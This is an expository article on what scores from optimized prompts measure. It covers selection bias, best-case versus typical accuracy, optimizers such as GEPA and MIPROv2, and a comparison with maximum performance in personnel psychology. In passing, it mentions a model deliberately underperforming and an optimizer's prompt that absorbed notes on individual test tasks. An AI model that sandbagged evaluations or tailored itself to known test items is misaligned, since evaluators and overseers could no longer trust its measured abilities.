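# What Scores from Optimized Prompts Measure: Best-Case and Typical Performance of Language Models

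## How an optimized prompt gets its score

Researchers usually measure how well a language model does a task by running it on a benchmark, a set of test items with known answers, and reporting the share it gets right. The model receives each item inside a prompt, which also holds the instructions, the answer format and sometimes a few worked examples. The score depends heavily on this surrounding text. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested some 5,000 rewordings of benchmark instructions across 20 models. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" cut the performance of one model, Flan-T5-large, by 28% on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%.

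A prompt optimizer automates the search for good wordings, which people used to do by hand. It proposes prompts, scores them on labelled items and returns the one that scored best. That prompt often scores far above the benchmark's own, and it isn't obvious what the higher score measures.

### One model, two scores

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, an inexpensive Google model, on 559 chess puzzles. With the one-line prompt "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move," the model solved 26.3%. An optimizer called SIMBA then used a separate set of 559 puzzles to produce prompts of about 930 characters, mostly worked examples with some chess advice. With those prompts, the same model, its weights unchanged, solved 33.9% of the original puzzles. This put it ahead of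 GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2, which had beaten it by more than five percentage points on the one-line prompt.

There are three ways to read the 33.9%:

1. It is a limit on capability, roughly the best this model can do on such puzzles with any prompt.
2. It is what a motivated user would get after some effort spent looking for a good prompt.
3. It is a by-product of the search. Try enough prompts and one of them will score high.

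The score is an unreliable estimate of the model's limit. Lesort and colleagues ran five other optimizers from the same starting point, and their final scores ranged from 27.0% to 33.2%. An evaluator who had run only the weakest would have underestimated the model's limit by nearly seven points. A search can show that a good prompt exists, but it may stop improving because it has run out of budget or new prompts to try, even if a better prompt exists.

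*Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) offers a serious argument for the motivated-user reading. It found that optimizing prompts changed which model ranked first, and it recommends optimization as a standard step whenever the evaluation serves an application. But the chess user needs several hundred labelled puzzles and a stronger model to write the prompts (here Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solves 55.4% by itself). The user must also want to solve puzzles rather than play games, since the optimized prompts brought no statistically significant improvement in average move quality in short games against the chess engine Stockfish.

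The by-product reading sounds cynical, and sometimes it is simply correct. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) compared 36 prompts on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models sort into toxic and harmless. The best prompt gained 0.019 in balanced accuracy on the worst-served group of comments. Chance alone would hand the best of 36 equally good prompts a gain of 0.027. Luck explains much less of the chess result, because SIMBA never touched the scoring puzzles and the figure averages three separate searches. (Those puzzles did serve to single out SIMBA from the six optimizers, which flatters it a little.)

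*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the same concern into two questions. The first is which prompt happened to score best on the items used in the search. The second is what accuracy to expect on new items after running the same search with the same budget and using whichever prompt it returns. The answers can differ only if someone searches for a prompt. To see how much they differ, one has to look at how an optimizer uses its data.

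### The search loop

The default prompt is the fixed prompt that a benchmark supplies, and it serves as the baseline. In the chess study, it was the one-line instruction. The development set contains the labelled items that the optimizer uses to propose and choose prompts. Developers often divide it into a training part, from which the optimizer learns, and a validation part, on which it ranks candidate prompts. They use the held-out set only to compute the final score.

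Many systems also chain several prompts into a pipeline, a fixed arrangement of prompts, tools and model calls that evaluators score as a whole. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes one for HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from two Wikipedia articles. The pipeline uses one prompt twice to generate search queries and another to generate the answer. Only the final answer has a label, so when it is wrong the optimizer has to infer which prompt caused the error.

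The same paper sets out a general loop that covers older and newer optimizers alike:

1. Propose a candidate, meaning new text for one or more prompts in the pipeline.
2. Run the pipeline with that candidate on a batch of development items and average the scores.
3. Record the result and use it to steer the next proposal.
4. Repeat until the search budget runs out.
5. Return the candidate with the best score.

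The evaluator then runs the returned prompt on the held-out set. The accuracy from this run is a separate number from the accuracy in step 5, but either can be reported as "the optimized score".

### MIPROv2 and GEPA

MIPROv2 descends from the optimizer that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced. It builds a prompt by choosing from a set of candidate instructions and worked examples. According to the documentation of DSPy, an open-source framework for building and optimizing pipelines, MIPROv2 first runs training items through the pipeline and keeps the ones the model gets right as worked examples, a step called bootstrapping. A model then reads summaries of the data and the pipeline's code, some of the bootstrapped examples, and a random tip such as "be concise", and writes candidate instructions.

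MIPROv2 then has to choose among the candidate instructions and example sets. With 18 of each, a single prompt has 324 possible combinations and a two-prompt pipeline has about 105,000. MIPROv2 therefore uses Bayesian optimization, in which a statistical model uses the results of past trials to predict which combinations are worth trying next. Each trial tests a combination on a batch of 35 validation items by default. Every five trials, MIPROv2 runs the combination with the best average so far on the full validation set, and it eventually returns the one that scores highest in these full runs. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of this method, which is that the set of candidates is fixed, so bad results can steer the search away from an instruction but can't lead to a better one being written.

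*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite prompts based on their failures. Each round runs an existing candidate set of prompts on three training items and records the model's reasoning, along with written feedback such as an error message or a list of documents the search missed. A "reflection" model uses this record to revise one prompt in the pipeline. If the revision does better on the same three items, GEPA adds it to the pool of candidates and scores it on the whole validation set. At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest validation average.

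GEPA chooses which candidate prompt to revise by sampling from those that hold the top score on at least one validation item, favouring those that lead on many. If it always revised the current leader, the search would tend to get stuck. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore stay in the pool if it solves a few items that no other candidate can.

An optimizer can change a prompt drastically. In the HotpotQA pipeline, the prompt for the second search was originally "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version is about a page long and tells the model to search for whatever the first search missed. In the prompt's own example, the summary covers a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, so the model should search for the population of the Madeira archipelago. After GEPA revised the pipeline's prompts in this way, the accuracy of GPT-4.1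 Mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 38% to 69% on held-out questions.

More recent optimizers mostly keep the loop but have an agent run it, meaning a model that calls tools repeatedly and decides what to do next. In ReAPO, introduced in *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026), one agent inspects the worst-scoring items, edits the prompts and re-runs the evaluation, usually for five rounds. ReAPO has no validation stage and returns whichever version scored best on the training items. It also follows a single line of revisions, so an early mistake can persist. On an insurance-claims task, an early edit told the model to answer in plain text instead of through the submission tool. Every later version kept that instruction, and GEPA scored ten points higher. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) departs further from the loop by having its agent choose the final prompt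 based on the whole search history, and the agent may choose one that didn't score highest.

None of these designs is best in every case. In the chess study, GEPA gave the best average result for four of the eight models but improved Flash Lite by less than a point.

### Choices that move the number

Before a search for an optimized prompt begins, someone decides which prompts it may consider, and that choice affects the score. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on held-out HotpotQA questions. It scored 36.1% with the default prompt, 36.8% when the optimizer MIPRO was restricted to instructions, and 46.4% when MIPRO was allowed to use worked examples. For the same model, the optimized score was about one point or ten points above the default, depending on what the search could include.

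The score also depends on which model writes the prompts. Dumitrescu and colleagues showed their optimizer only the overall score after each round, with no details of failures. With GPT-4.1 Mini writing the prompts, HotpotQA accuracy stayed at 39.3%, no better than the default. With GPT-5 writing them for the same GPT-4.1 Mini, accuracy reached 66.8%. They attribute the gain to GPT-5 already knowing how such tasks work and writing that knowledge into the prompt. If so, part of the score comes from GPT-5, which makes it hard to interpret the score as a limit on GPT-4.1 Mini.

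An optimizer improves what the metric measures and may damage other aspects of the response. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and a third optimizer, TextGrad, on HotpotQA with prompts that also required a fixed output format with citations. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 21 to 34 points, while the share of responses with valid citations fell by a net 11 to 42 points. Most of the damage occurred because the new prompts made the model reason before answering, and a limit of 200 tokens (word fragments) cut off between 14% and 47% of responses before any answer appeared. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens removed the cut-offs and increased accuracy further. The score therefore depends on the output limit as well as the prompt.

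The score can also depend on the search budget. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* describes three presets, light, medium and heavy, which try 6, 12 and 18 candidates. For a two-prompt pipeline with 100 items, they use roughly 1,330, 1,740 and 2,045 scored runs. An older DSPy page shows that MIPROv2's presets also cap the validation set, at 100, 300 and 1,000 items, so a heavier preset tries more candidates and can compare them on more items. To compare the two optimizers fairly, Agrawal and colleagues recorded how many runs MIPROv2 used on each benchmark, between 2,270 and 6,926, and held GEPA to about the same number. But a bigger budget doesn't guarantee a better prompt. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) reports that a simpler search equalled GEPA's average accuracy on GPT-4.1 Mini at lower cost, though this result comes from a single run.

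The data used to choose the winning prompt deserves the most suspicion. If the user supplies no validation set, DSPy's GEPA uses the training items both to write prompts and to choose among them, so a prompt can score well because it contains details of those items. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and came to include lessons listed under the names of individual tasks, with exact file paths and literal error strings. Scoring that prompt on those tasks would measure how well the model follows notes written about them.

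Even without memorization, choosing the top scorer on a few items favours prompts that scored well partly by chance, an effect known as selection bias or the winner's curse. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the search chose its prompt using 24 validation tasks. On 500 held-out tasks, which shared no topics with those used in the search, that prompt raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the 24 validation tasks.

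The held-out set also needs its own baseline, because sets of items differ in difficulty. On ScoNe, a collection of logic puzzles about negation, the default prompt scored 57.0% on the training items and 69.1% on the held-out ones, so the held-out puzzles were easier. MIPRO's prompt scored 74.6% and 79.4%. Its score was higher on the held-out items, but its gain over the default prompt fell from 17.6 points to 10.3.

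### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the items it could have contained, so even a fixed prompt's score would vary from sample to sample. For a true accuracy *p* and *n* independent items, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so halving it requires four times as many items. With 200 items and 60% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 53% to 67%.

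The same formula applies inside the search, where the samples are smaller. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is more than 8 points for a MIPROv2 batch of 35 items and about 5 points for a validation set of 100. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) capped validation sets at 100 items when comparing default with optimized prompts. Optimizers routinely choose between candidates whose scores differ by less than 5 points.

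For the chess puzzles, the standard error is about 2 points on each score. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 2.7 points, so the 7.6-point gain is hard to attribute to the random choice of puzzles. Comparing the prompts puzzle by puzzle would usually reduce the error, since both are tested on the same easy and hard positions.

Asking the same questions repeatedly does not make up for having too few of them. Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest, asking each question five times. GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 49.3% to 59.3%, a gain equivalent to three questions. Averaging five attempts reduces the effect of randomness in the model's answers, but with only 30 questions the standard error is still between 4 and 9 points, depending on how consistently the model gets the same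 ones right. When Dumitrescu and colleagues re-ran the released GEPA prompts five times, the AIME prompt scored below the 50.7% of their own optimizer, so almost none of the ten-point gain remained. They were promoting a rival method, so their result should be treated with some caution, but GEPA's HotpotQA prompt kept its score in the high sixties in the same re-run.

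## Choosing the quantity to estimate

A standard error measures how far a score may lie from the true value, but a model has one true value for each prompt. An evaluator can estimate the best, the average or the worst of these values, or the value for the prompt that a search would find. These quantities can differ by far more than the sampling error, and choosing a different one can reverse the ranking of two models.

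### Two models and five prompts

Suppose that people use models A and B for the same task and write only five different prompts. The percentages below are true accuracies, meaning what each prompt would score on an unlimited supply of items.

| Prompt | Share of users who write it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50 | 66 |
| 2 | 30% | 55 | 66 |
| 3 | 20% | 60 | 67 |
| 4 | 15% | 62 | 68 |
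| 5 | 5% | 78 | 70 |

Model A depends heavily on wording, and few people write its best prompt. Model B does about equally well with all five.

Let *s*ᵢ be a model's accuracy with prompt *i*, *w*ᵢ the share of users who write that prompt, and *m* the number of prompts, ordered from worst to best. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of users whose prompt gives an accuracy of *x* or less, with *F*(*s*₀) = 0. The candidates for "the" accuracy of each model are then:

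| Quantity | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max *s*ᵢ | 78 | 70 |
| Plain average | (1/*m*) Σ *s*ᵢ | 61.0 | 67.4 |
| Average weighted by use | Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| Median over users | smallest *x* with *F*(*x*) ≥ 0.5 | 55 | 66 |
| 95% quantile over users | smallest *x* with *F*(*x*) ≥ 0.95 | 62 | 68 |
| Minimum | min *s*ᵢ | 50 | 66 |
| Expected best of *k* = 3 tries | Σ *s*ᵢ [*F*(*s*ᵢ)ᵏ − *F*(*s*ᵢ₋₁)ᵏ] | 62.0 | 67.6 |

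Model A does better than the other model on the maximum but worse on every other measure in the table. The maximum is a model's best-case performance, which is the right quantity for someone who controls the prompt. A company that uses the fifth prompt with model A gives all its customers 78% accuracy, regardless of what prompts they would have written themselves.

Allowing more prompts can only raise the maximum and lower the minimum, so neither means much until the evaluator states which prompts are allowed. For most purposes, the set should exclude prompts with notes on individual test items, like GEPA's for Terminal-Bench. The minimum has a narrower use than the maximum, since it suits someone who needs a lower bound on performance and can't control the prompts people write.

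The plain average depends on how many versions of each prompt happen to be in the set, so it is less neutral than it looks. Adding five near-copies of the fifth prompt raises A's average to 69.5 and B's to 68.7, which puts A ahead even though users' behavior has not changed. Weighting each prompt by how often users write it removes this problem, because adding near-copies only divides the same users among more prompts. This weighted average is typical performance. The practical difficulty is finding out what users write.

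Quantiles show how accuracy varies across users, which an average does not. Model A averages 56.7%, but no user gets that accuracy. Most get 50% or 55%, and a few get 78%. Quantiles also depend on how the prompts are weighted. The table weights each prompt by its number of users, and B leads at the 95% quantile by 68% to 62%. If an evaluator weights the five prompts equally instead, A leads by 78% to 70%.

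### Users who try more than once

Many people rewrite a prompt that gives bad answers. The expected best score over *k* tries is a simple model of the performance a motivated user gets, where *k* represents the user's effort.

Suppose each try is an independent draw from the prompts that users write. With three tries on model A, the chance that every prompt scores 62% or less is 0.95³, or about 0.857, so the user finds the 78% prompt only 14.3% of the time. Weighting each prompt's score by its chance of being the best of the three gives an expected best score of 62.0% for A and 67.6% for B. More tries help A more because it has more room to improve, but A doesn't overtake B until the twelfth try, when the expected best scores are 69.2% for A and 68.8% for B.

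This assumes that users can tell which of their prompts is best. Someone who can't, and keeps one of the three at random, can expect the weighted average of 56.7. Real users are probably somewhere in between, since they see the model's answers but seldom have labelled items to score them on. Their tries are also unlikely to be independent. A second attempt is usually a variation on the first, so one person's three prompts probably differ less than three strangers' prompts would.

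### Tune-then-deploy performance

An optimizer does have labelled items, but only a limited number, so it can pick the wrong prompt. Zhang and colleagues define a quantity that allows for this. Their *B* is the search budget and has nothing to do with model B:

θ(*B*) = E[*s*(*â*)], where *â* = *T*(*D*, *U*; *B*)

Here *D* is the development set, *U* is the randomness inside the optimizer, and *T* is the optimizer, which takes *D* and *U* and returns a prompt *â*. The function *s* gives the accuracy of *â* on new items. The expectation is over the development sets the evaluator could have drawn and the random choices the optimizer could have made, so θ(*B*) describes a procedure rather than any particular prompt.

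Suppose the optimizer in the example scores all five prompts on ten labelled items and returns the top scorer, breaking ties at random. If the prompts' errors are independent, it returns A's fifth prompt about 61% of the time. The rest of the time, it returns a worse prompt by chance. This gives model A a tune-then-deploy performance of about 70, well short of its maximum of 78. Model B's is about 68, barely above its plain average. Ten items are too few to distinguish B's prompts because they perform so similarly, but for the same reason, choosing the wrong one lowers performance very little.

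So A again scores higher, by less than three points. But the winning prompts' scores during the search would average about 83% for A and 84% for B, so an evaluator who reported those would rank the models in the wrong order.

θ(*B*) differs from the expected best of *k* in another way. The expected best can never fall as *k* grows. θ(*B*) can, for instance if the optimizer spends a larger budget on proposing more candidates without testing them on more items, which gives luck more chances to decide the winner. It also belongs to one optimizer. The six optimizers' scores in the chess study are better read as estimates of six different θ's than as six attempts at one limit.

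Estimating θ(*B*) properly takes a lot of computation because the search has to be repeated. A single held-out score estimates the accuracy of the one prompt that search returned, and another run might return a better or worse one. The three searches behind the 33.9% chess figure capture some of the optimizer's randomness, but all used the same development puzzles. SIREN, the reporting method that Zhang and colleagues propose, estimates a narrower quantity than θ(*B*) because it takes the completed search and its shortlist of prompts as given.

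### Letting the purpose pick the metric

Mizrahi and colleagues made the first broad case that evaluators should choose among such quantities based on the evaluation's purpose. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo reword the instructions of 25 tasks from two benchmarks and removed the faulty ones by hand, which left around 200 rewordings per task. They added 14 tasks for which other researchers had written alternative instructions. They collected more than 6.5 million scored responses across the 39 tasks, mostly from 16 open models, with a smaller test on four OpenAI models.

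Rankings turned out to depend on the wording. On one task from BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model T0pp came first with one valid instruction and ninth with another. Mizrahi and colleagues responded with three metrics for three kinds of reader:

- Maximum performance is for developers who build a model into one application with a fixed prompt and can search for the wording that suits it.
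- Average performance, taken with equal weight over all the rewordings, is for developers of language models, who should report how well a new model copes with different phrasings.
- The combined performance score is for choosing a model to run a platform with many tasks, such as a chatbot whose users write their own prompts. It equals maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)), with accuracies written as fractions.

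For the two models above, the combined score is 0.78 × 0.83 ≈ 0.65 for A and 0.70 × 0.974 ≈ 0.68 for B, so B scores higher.

Their most striking case is a task that asks for a rhyming word. Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for first place on maximum performance, at 0.74, but their averages were 0.17 and 0.15. A developer who found the right instruction would have had a usable model, but picking one of the other rewordings at random would usually have made it nearly useless.

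Some of that 0.74 may be luck, since it is the best score from a couple of hundred rewordings, each tested on at most 100 items. Mizrahi and colleagues advise checking the winning prompt on a new sample. But luck can't explain a gap of nearly 60 points. The age of the models is a better reason for caution. The open models had between 80 million and 15 billion parameters, and the newest OpenAI model was GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap in current systems. The argument for matching the metric to the purpose doesn't depend on these figures.

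A more serious objection to the metrics is that the combined score isn't the accuracy that any user gets. A model with a maximum of 0.90 and an average of 0.50 has a combined score of 0.54, and so does a model that scores 0.54 with every prompt. The first model is far better for a developer with a fixed prompt, while the second is slightly better for people who write prompts like those in the set. The combined score hides these differences, so reporting the maximum and the average separately would be clearer.

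The average gives equal weight to instructions that a language model wrote, so it equals typical performance only if users' prompts are distributed the same way.

A reported maximum can also be lower than the true maximum. Testing every rewording on every item was too expensive for the OpenAI models, so Mizrahi and colleagues tried all of them on 10 items, kept the best 100 for another 10 items, and ran the best 10 on the rest. This procedure would have eliminated an excellent instruction that scored poorly by chance on the first few items. The maximum they report for these models is therefore the best result of a limited search.

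The score from a benchmark's own instruction estimates neither the average nor the maximum, because that instruction is only one prompt in the distribution and its position there isn't known in advance. For the OpenAI models, the benchmark's instruction scored above the estimated average in 72.5% of cases, and for davinci, the oldest of them, it added 21 points on average. It generally scored below the estimated maximum.

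Some later benchmarks have several prompts built in. In *Evalita-LLM*, Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025) score each of ten Italian tasks with multiple prompts, because a single prompt may suit one model and badly handicap another. They first tested candidate prompts on a group of development models and discarded any that none of the models handled well. This is sensible for comparing models fairly, but an average over the remaining prompts leaves out some of the bad prompts that real users might write, so it may overstate typical performance.

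### Estimating the whole distribution

Every quantity in the tables above can be computed from the accuracy of each prompt, so an evaluator who knew all those accuracies could serve several purposes at once. But measuring them all is expensive. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, has about 14,000 questions, so running 100 prompts on all of them takes 1.4 million responses for each model.

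Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduce a method called PromptEval that needs only a small fraction of these. It treats the evaluation as a grid with one row per prompt and one column per item, where each cell is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The accuracy of a prompt is the average of its row. PromptEval fills in a few cells and estimates the rest:

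1. Choose a sample of cells so that each prompt, and each item, comes up about equally often.
2. Run the language model on those prompt-item pairs and mark the answers.
3. Fit a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ))), where *a*ᵢ measures how good prompt *i* is and *d*ⱼ how hard item *j* is.
4. Estimate each row's average by combining the marks for the items that the prompt did see with the predicted chances for those it didn't.
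5. Sort the estimates to get the distribution, and read off its average or any quantile.

The formula in step 3 is the Rasch model, which educational testers use to compare pupils who have answered different questions. It is needed here because 200 responses spread over 100 prompts leave only two items per prompt, so each prompt's raw accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The distribution of these raw accuracies would be far too wide. The Rasch model uses other prompts' results to estimate how hard each item is, so it can account for the fact that a prompt that failed on two hard items may be no worse than one that succeeded on two easy ones. Fuller versions of PromptEval also use features of the prompts' text, so that results for one prompt help estimate the accuracy of similar ones.

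Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on data where they already had the full grid. About 200 responses per task, roughly 1% of the cells, were usually enough to estimate the median accurately. They judged that a good estimate of the distribution requires the equivalent of two to four ordinary single-prompt evaluations.

The 5% and 95% quantiles needed more data than the median, so PromptEval is less reliable for estimating best-case performance than typical performance. The basic Rasch model also assumes that a better prompt improves the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every item. GEPA, by contrast, keeps prompts that do well on only a few items, on the assumption that a prompt can help with some items more than others. Errors from the Rasch assumption may partly cancel when PromptEval averages a prompt's results over all items, but they are another reason to re-test the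 apparent best prompt on new items.

PromptEval can't estimate performance on prompts outside the set it starts with, including those an optimizer would have written. Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose that set. They suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get. These readings are reasonable only if the set contains prompts in roughly the proportions that users write them. In the example with models A and B, the 95% quantile over prompts is A's best score, which only 5% of users get. An evaluator who knew how often people write each prompt could fix this by weighting PromptEval's row estimates before taking quantiles.

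Their results also suggest that the choice of quantity matters most for narrow tasks. They ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates. Each model's average score over all 57 subjects varied relatively little across templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first regardless of the template. Within a single subject, the gap between a model's best and worst templates was typically around 10 points. A template that hurts in one subject can help in another, so averaging over subjects hides much of the variation that a user with one narrow task would see.

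### Typical and maximum performance in people

Personnel psychologists faced a similar choice decades earlier. In 1960 Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of maximum performance, such as ability tests, from tests of typical performance, which investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied this distinction to job performance in 1988, using supermarket cashiers. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) lists the conditions Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli set for each type. People show maximum performance when they know they are being evaluated, have been told to try hard, and need to keep up the effort only briefly. They show typical performance when they work over a long period, unaware of being evaluated and without instructions to do their very best.

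According to Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, cashiers' speed under observation (maximum performance) correlated only slightly with their speed on an ordinary day (typical performance). Supervisors' ratings of the cashiers were more closely related to maximum performance than to typical performance. Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, find this unsurprising because employees tend to work harder when a supervisor is watching.

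In Klehe and Anderson's own experiment, 138 students spent 90 minutes looking up product prices on two retailers' websites. For five minutes in the middle, the experimenter was present and the conditions called for maximum performance. Performance in those five minutes correlated at 0.70 with performance before them and at 0.56 with performance afterwards, much more strongly than among the cashiers. The students also worked harder during those minutes, and ability mattered more once nearly everyone was trying. Scores on a test of relevant knowledge correlated with performance at 0.50 in the maximum period, compared with 0.33 and 0.25 in the typical periods, while the correlation between effort and performance fell by about half.

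Across the wider literature, the correlation between typical and maximum performance is around 0.4, but that figure is less certain than it seems. Klehe and Latham quote a 2007 review by Sackett, which found that few studies had measured both kinds of performance on the same task, at the same time and with equal reliability.

Employers can make the same mistake as buyers of language models. Cascio and Aguinis point out that applicants take hiring tests under maximum conditions, while employers usually judge job performance under typical ones. They suggest this mismatch may be one reason hiring tests rarely account for more than a quarter of the variation in job performance. Someone who picks model A for its 78% score and then lets staff write their own prompts creates a similar mismatch.

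Sackett's requirements also apply here. A comparison between best-case and typical performance should use the same items and output limit and equally precise measurements, or the gap will partly reflect those differences. Klehe and Latham criticize several studies for using the highest value seen under ordinary conditions to measure maximum performance. An evaluator who runs many ordinary prompts and reports the top score does much the same thing, and selection bias will inflate the result.

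But the analogy doesn't extend to the cause of the gap. A cashier's typical and maximum performance differ largely because of motivation. Unless a model deliberately underperforms, the gap between its typical and best-case scores comes mostly from the prompts people write. Typical performance therefore depends on both the model and its users. It can rise without any change to the model, for example if users take a course in prompting or a company adds a good template to its software.

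The performer also receives different help. The experimenter who watched the students didn't tell them where to find the prices, but an optimizer can add worked examples and advice to the prompt, some of it from a stronger model. This is more like giving a cashier notes from a more experienced colleague than asking the cashier to hurry.

Finally, an employer can create the conditions for maximum performance by watching workers and asking for their full effort. No such instruction reliably brings out a model's best performance, so the evaluator has to search for the right prompt and may not find it.

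## Checking how much of the gain comes from the search

If the search finds a prompt that scores well above the default, part of the gain may be selection bias. An evaluator can predict roughly how large this bias is and then remove it or test for it. Any remaining gain may still be limited to one task or one model, and finding out requires a different kind of check.

### Why the winner's score is too high

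Suppose an evaluator scores 30 prompts on the same 200 items, and every prompt has a true accuracy of exactly 60%. The standard error of each score is 3.46 points. If the evaluator had picked one prompt in advance, its error would average zero. But the evaluator picks the highest score, and because the prompts are equally good, that is the score with the largest positive error. The largest of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score is about 2.04 × 3.46 ≈ 7.1 points too high. The evaluator reports about 67% instead of 60%.

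In practice the errors aren't independent, because every prompt faces the same items. If the 200 items happen to be easy, all 30 scores rise together, which does nothing to decide the winner. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts can do that. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of ρ, and σ is the standard error of one score, this separate part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), so:

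selection bias ≈ κ(*K*) × σ × √(1 − ρ)

Here *K* is the number of prompts, and κ(*K*) is the average value of the largest of *K* standard normal draws. κ(*K*) is 1.54 for 10 prompts, 2.04 for 30 and 2.51 for 100. With ρ = 0.75, the square root is 0.5, and the bias in the example falls to about 3.5 points.

An evaluator can estimate ρ from the item-level results. If two prompts each score 60% and their errors are independent, they would disagree on 48% of the items, with one right and the other wrong. At ρ = 0.75 they disagree on only 12%. So a search among light rewordings of one instruction should produce less bias than a search among prompts that change many answers. The number of items matters more than the number of candidates. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the bias by about 60%, while using four times as many items halves it.

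Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a more general formula, which allows some prompts to be better than others:

overstatement = κ(*K*) × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²) + E[*c*]

In this formula, *e* is the standard deviation of each prompt's separate error, *s* is the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies, and *c* is the error they all share, which averages zero on items not used in earlier choices. If the prompts are equally accurate, *s* is zero and the formula reduces to the one above. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, the bias in the correlated example drops from 3.5 points to about 1.8, because the choice of winner depends more on true accuracy and less on error.

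Hu and Tang credit the underlying result to work that includes Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper on "the optimizer's curse". Smith and Winkler argued that, in decisions generally, someone who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased.

A simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows how this can make two identical systems look different. All the prompts had the same true accuracy, and each was scored on 500 items. The best score was 1.5 points too high with 3 candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50. When one system had 50 candidates and the other had 3, the system with 50 had the higher best score 94% of the time.

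An ordinary confidence interval around the winner's score doesn't solve the problem. In a similar simulation with 50 equally good prompts, such intervals contained the true accuracy 49% of the time instead of 95%, and every interval that missed was too high. The intervals were wider than they needed to be, but they were centred on the winner's inflated score.

### The bias in GEPA and MIPROv2

Real optimizers don't draw their candidates independently, and they reuse the same validation items throughout the search. To see how much bias this produces, Hu and Tang ran GEPA and MIPROv2 with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and also scored the resulting prompts on 600 held-out items.

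With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 scored runs, GEPA's validation scores showed a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, a question-sorting task, but the gain on held-out items was 19.2 points. On Banking77, where the model sorts bank customers' queries by topic, the gain was 18.8 points on validation items and 1.2 on held-out items. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the prompt gained 6.2 points on validation items but lost 0.9 points on held-out items.

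Sixteen items is a very small validation set, and most of the bias disappeared with 256. At a budget of 2,250 runs, the overstatement on TREC was 26.5 points with 16 items and slightly negative with 256. On Banking77 it fell from 18.8 points to 3.7. (These results concern validation scores. GEPA's published gains come from separate test sets.)

The small validation set didn't lead to much worse prompts for GEPA, though. Its held-out gain on TREC was 18.5 points with 16 validation items and 19.0 with 256, probably because scoring each candidate on fewer items left budget for about ten times as many candidates. A search can therefore return a good prompt along with a validation score that is far too high. MIPROv2, which searches a fixed set of instructions, did benefit from more items. Its held-out gain was 5.8 points with 16 items and 11.4 with 256.

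The formula gets the order of magnitude right but isn't accurate enough to use as a correction. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was between 1.1 and 1.9 times the predicted value. For MIPROv2 on TREC, the predicted overstatement was 9.0 points and the actual overstatement was 5.5. A corrected score has to come from data that wasn't used to choose the prompt.

### A fresh held-out set

The simplest remedy is to score the default prompt and the winning prompt once each on a held-out set. Luck on the development items doesn't carry over to new ones, so the selection bias is zero on average, however many candidates the optimizer tried.

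*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this split has a different purpose here than in ordinary machine learning. Prompting leaves the model's weights fixed, so the model can't learn the development items through training, and the split mainly keeps the choice of prompt from biasing the score. (It also guards against memorized items in the prompt, like those in GEPA's for Terminal-Bench.)

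The main drawback is that some labelled data must be kept out of the search. The extra model calls usually take little compute. Hu and Tang tried the remedy on loops in which a model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept whatever scored best on 16 items. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items took 128 runs, a tenth of the search's nominal budget. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7.

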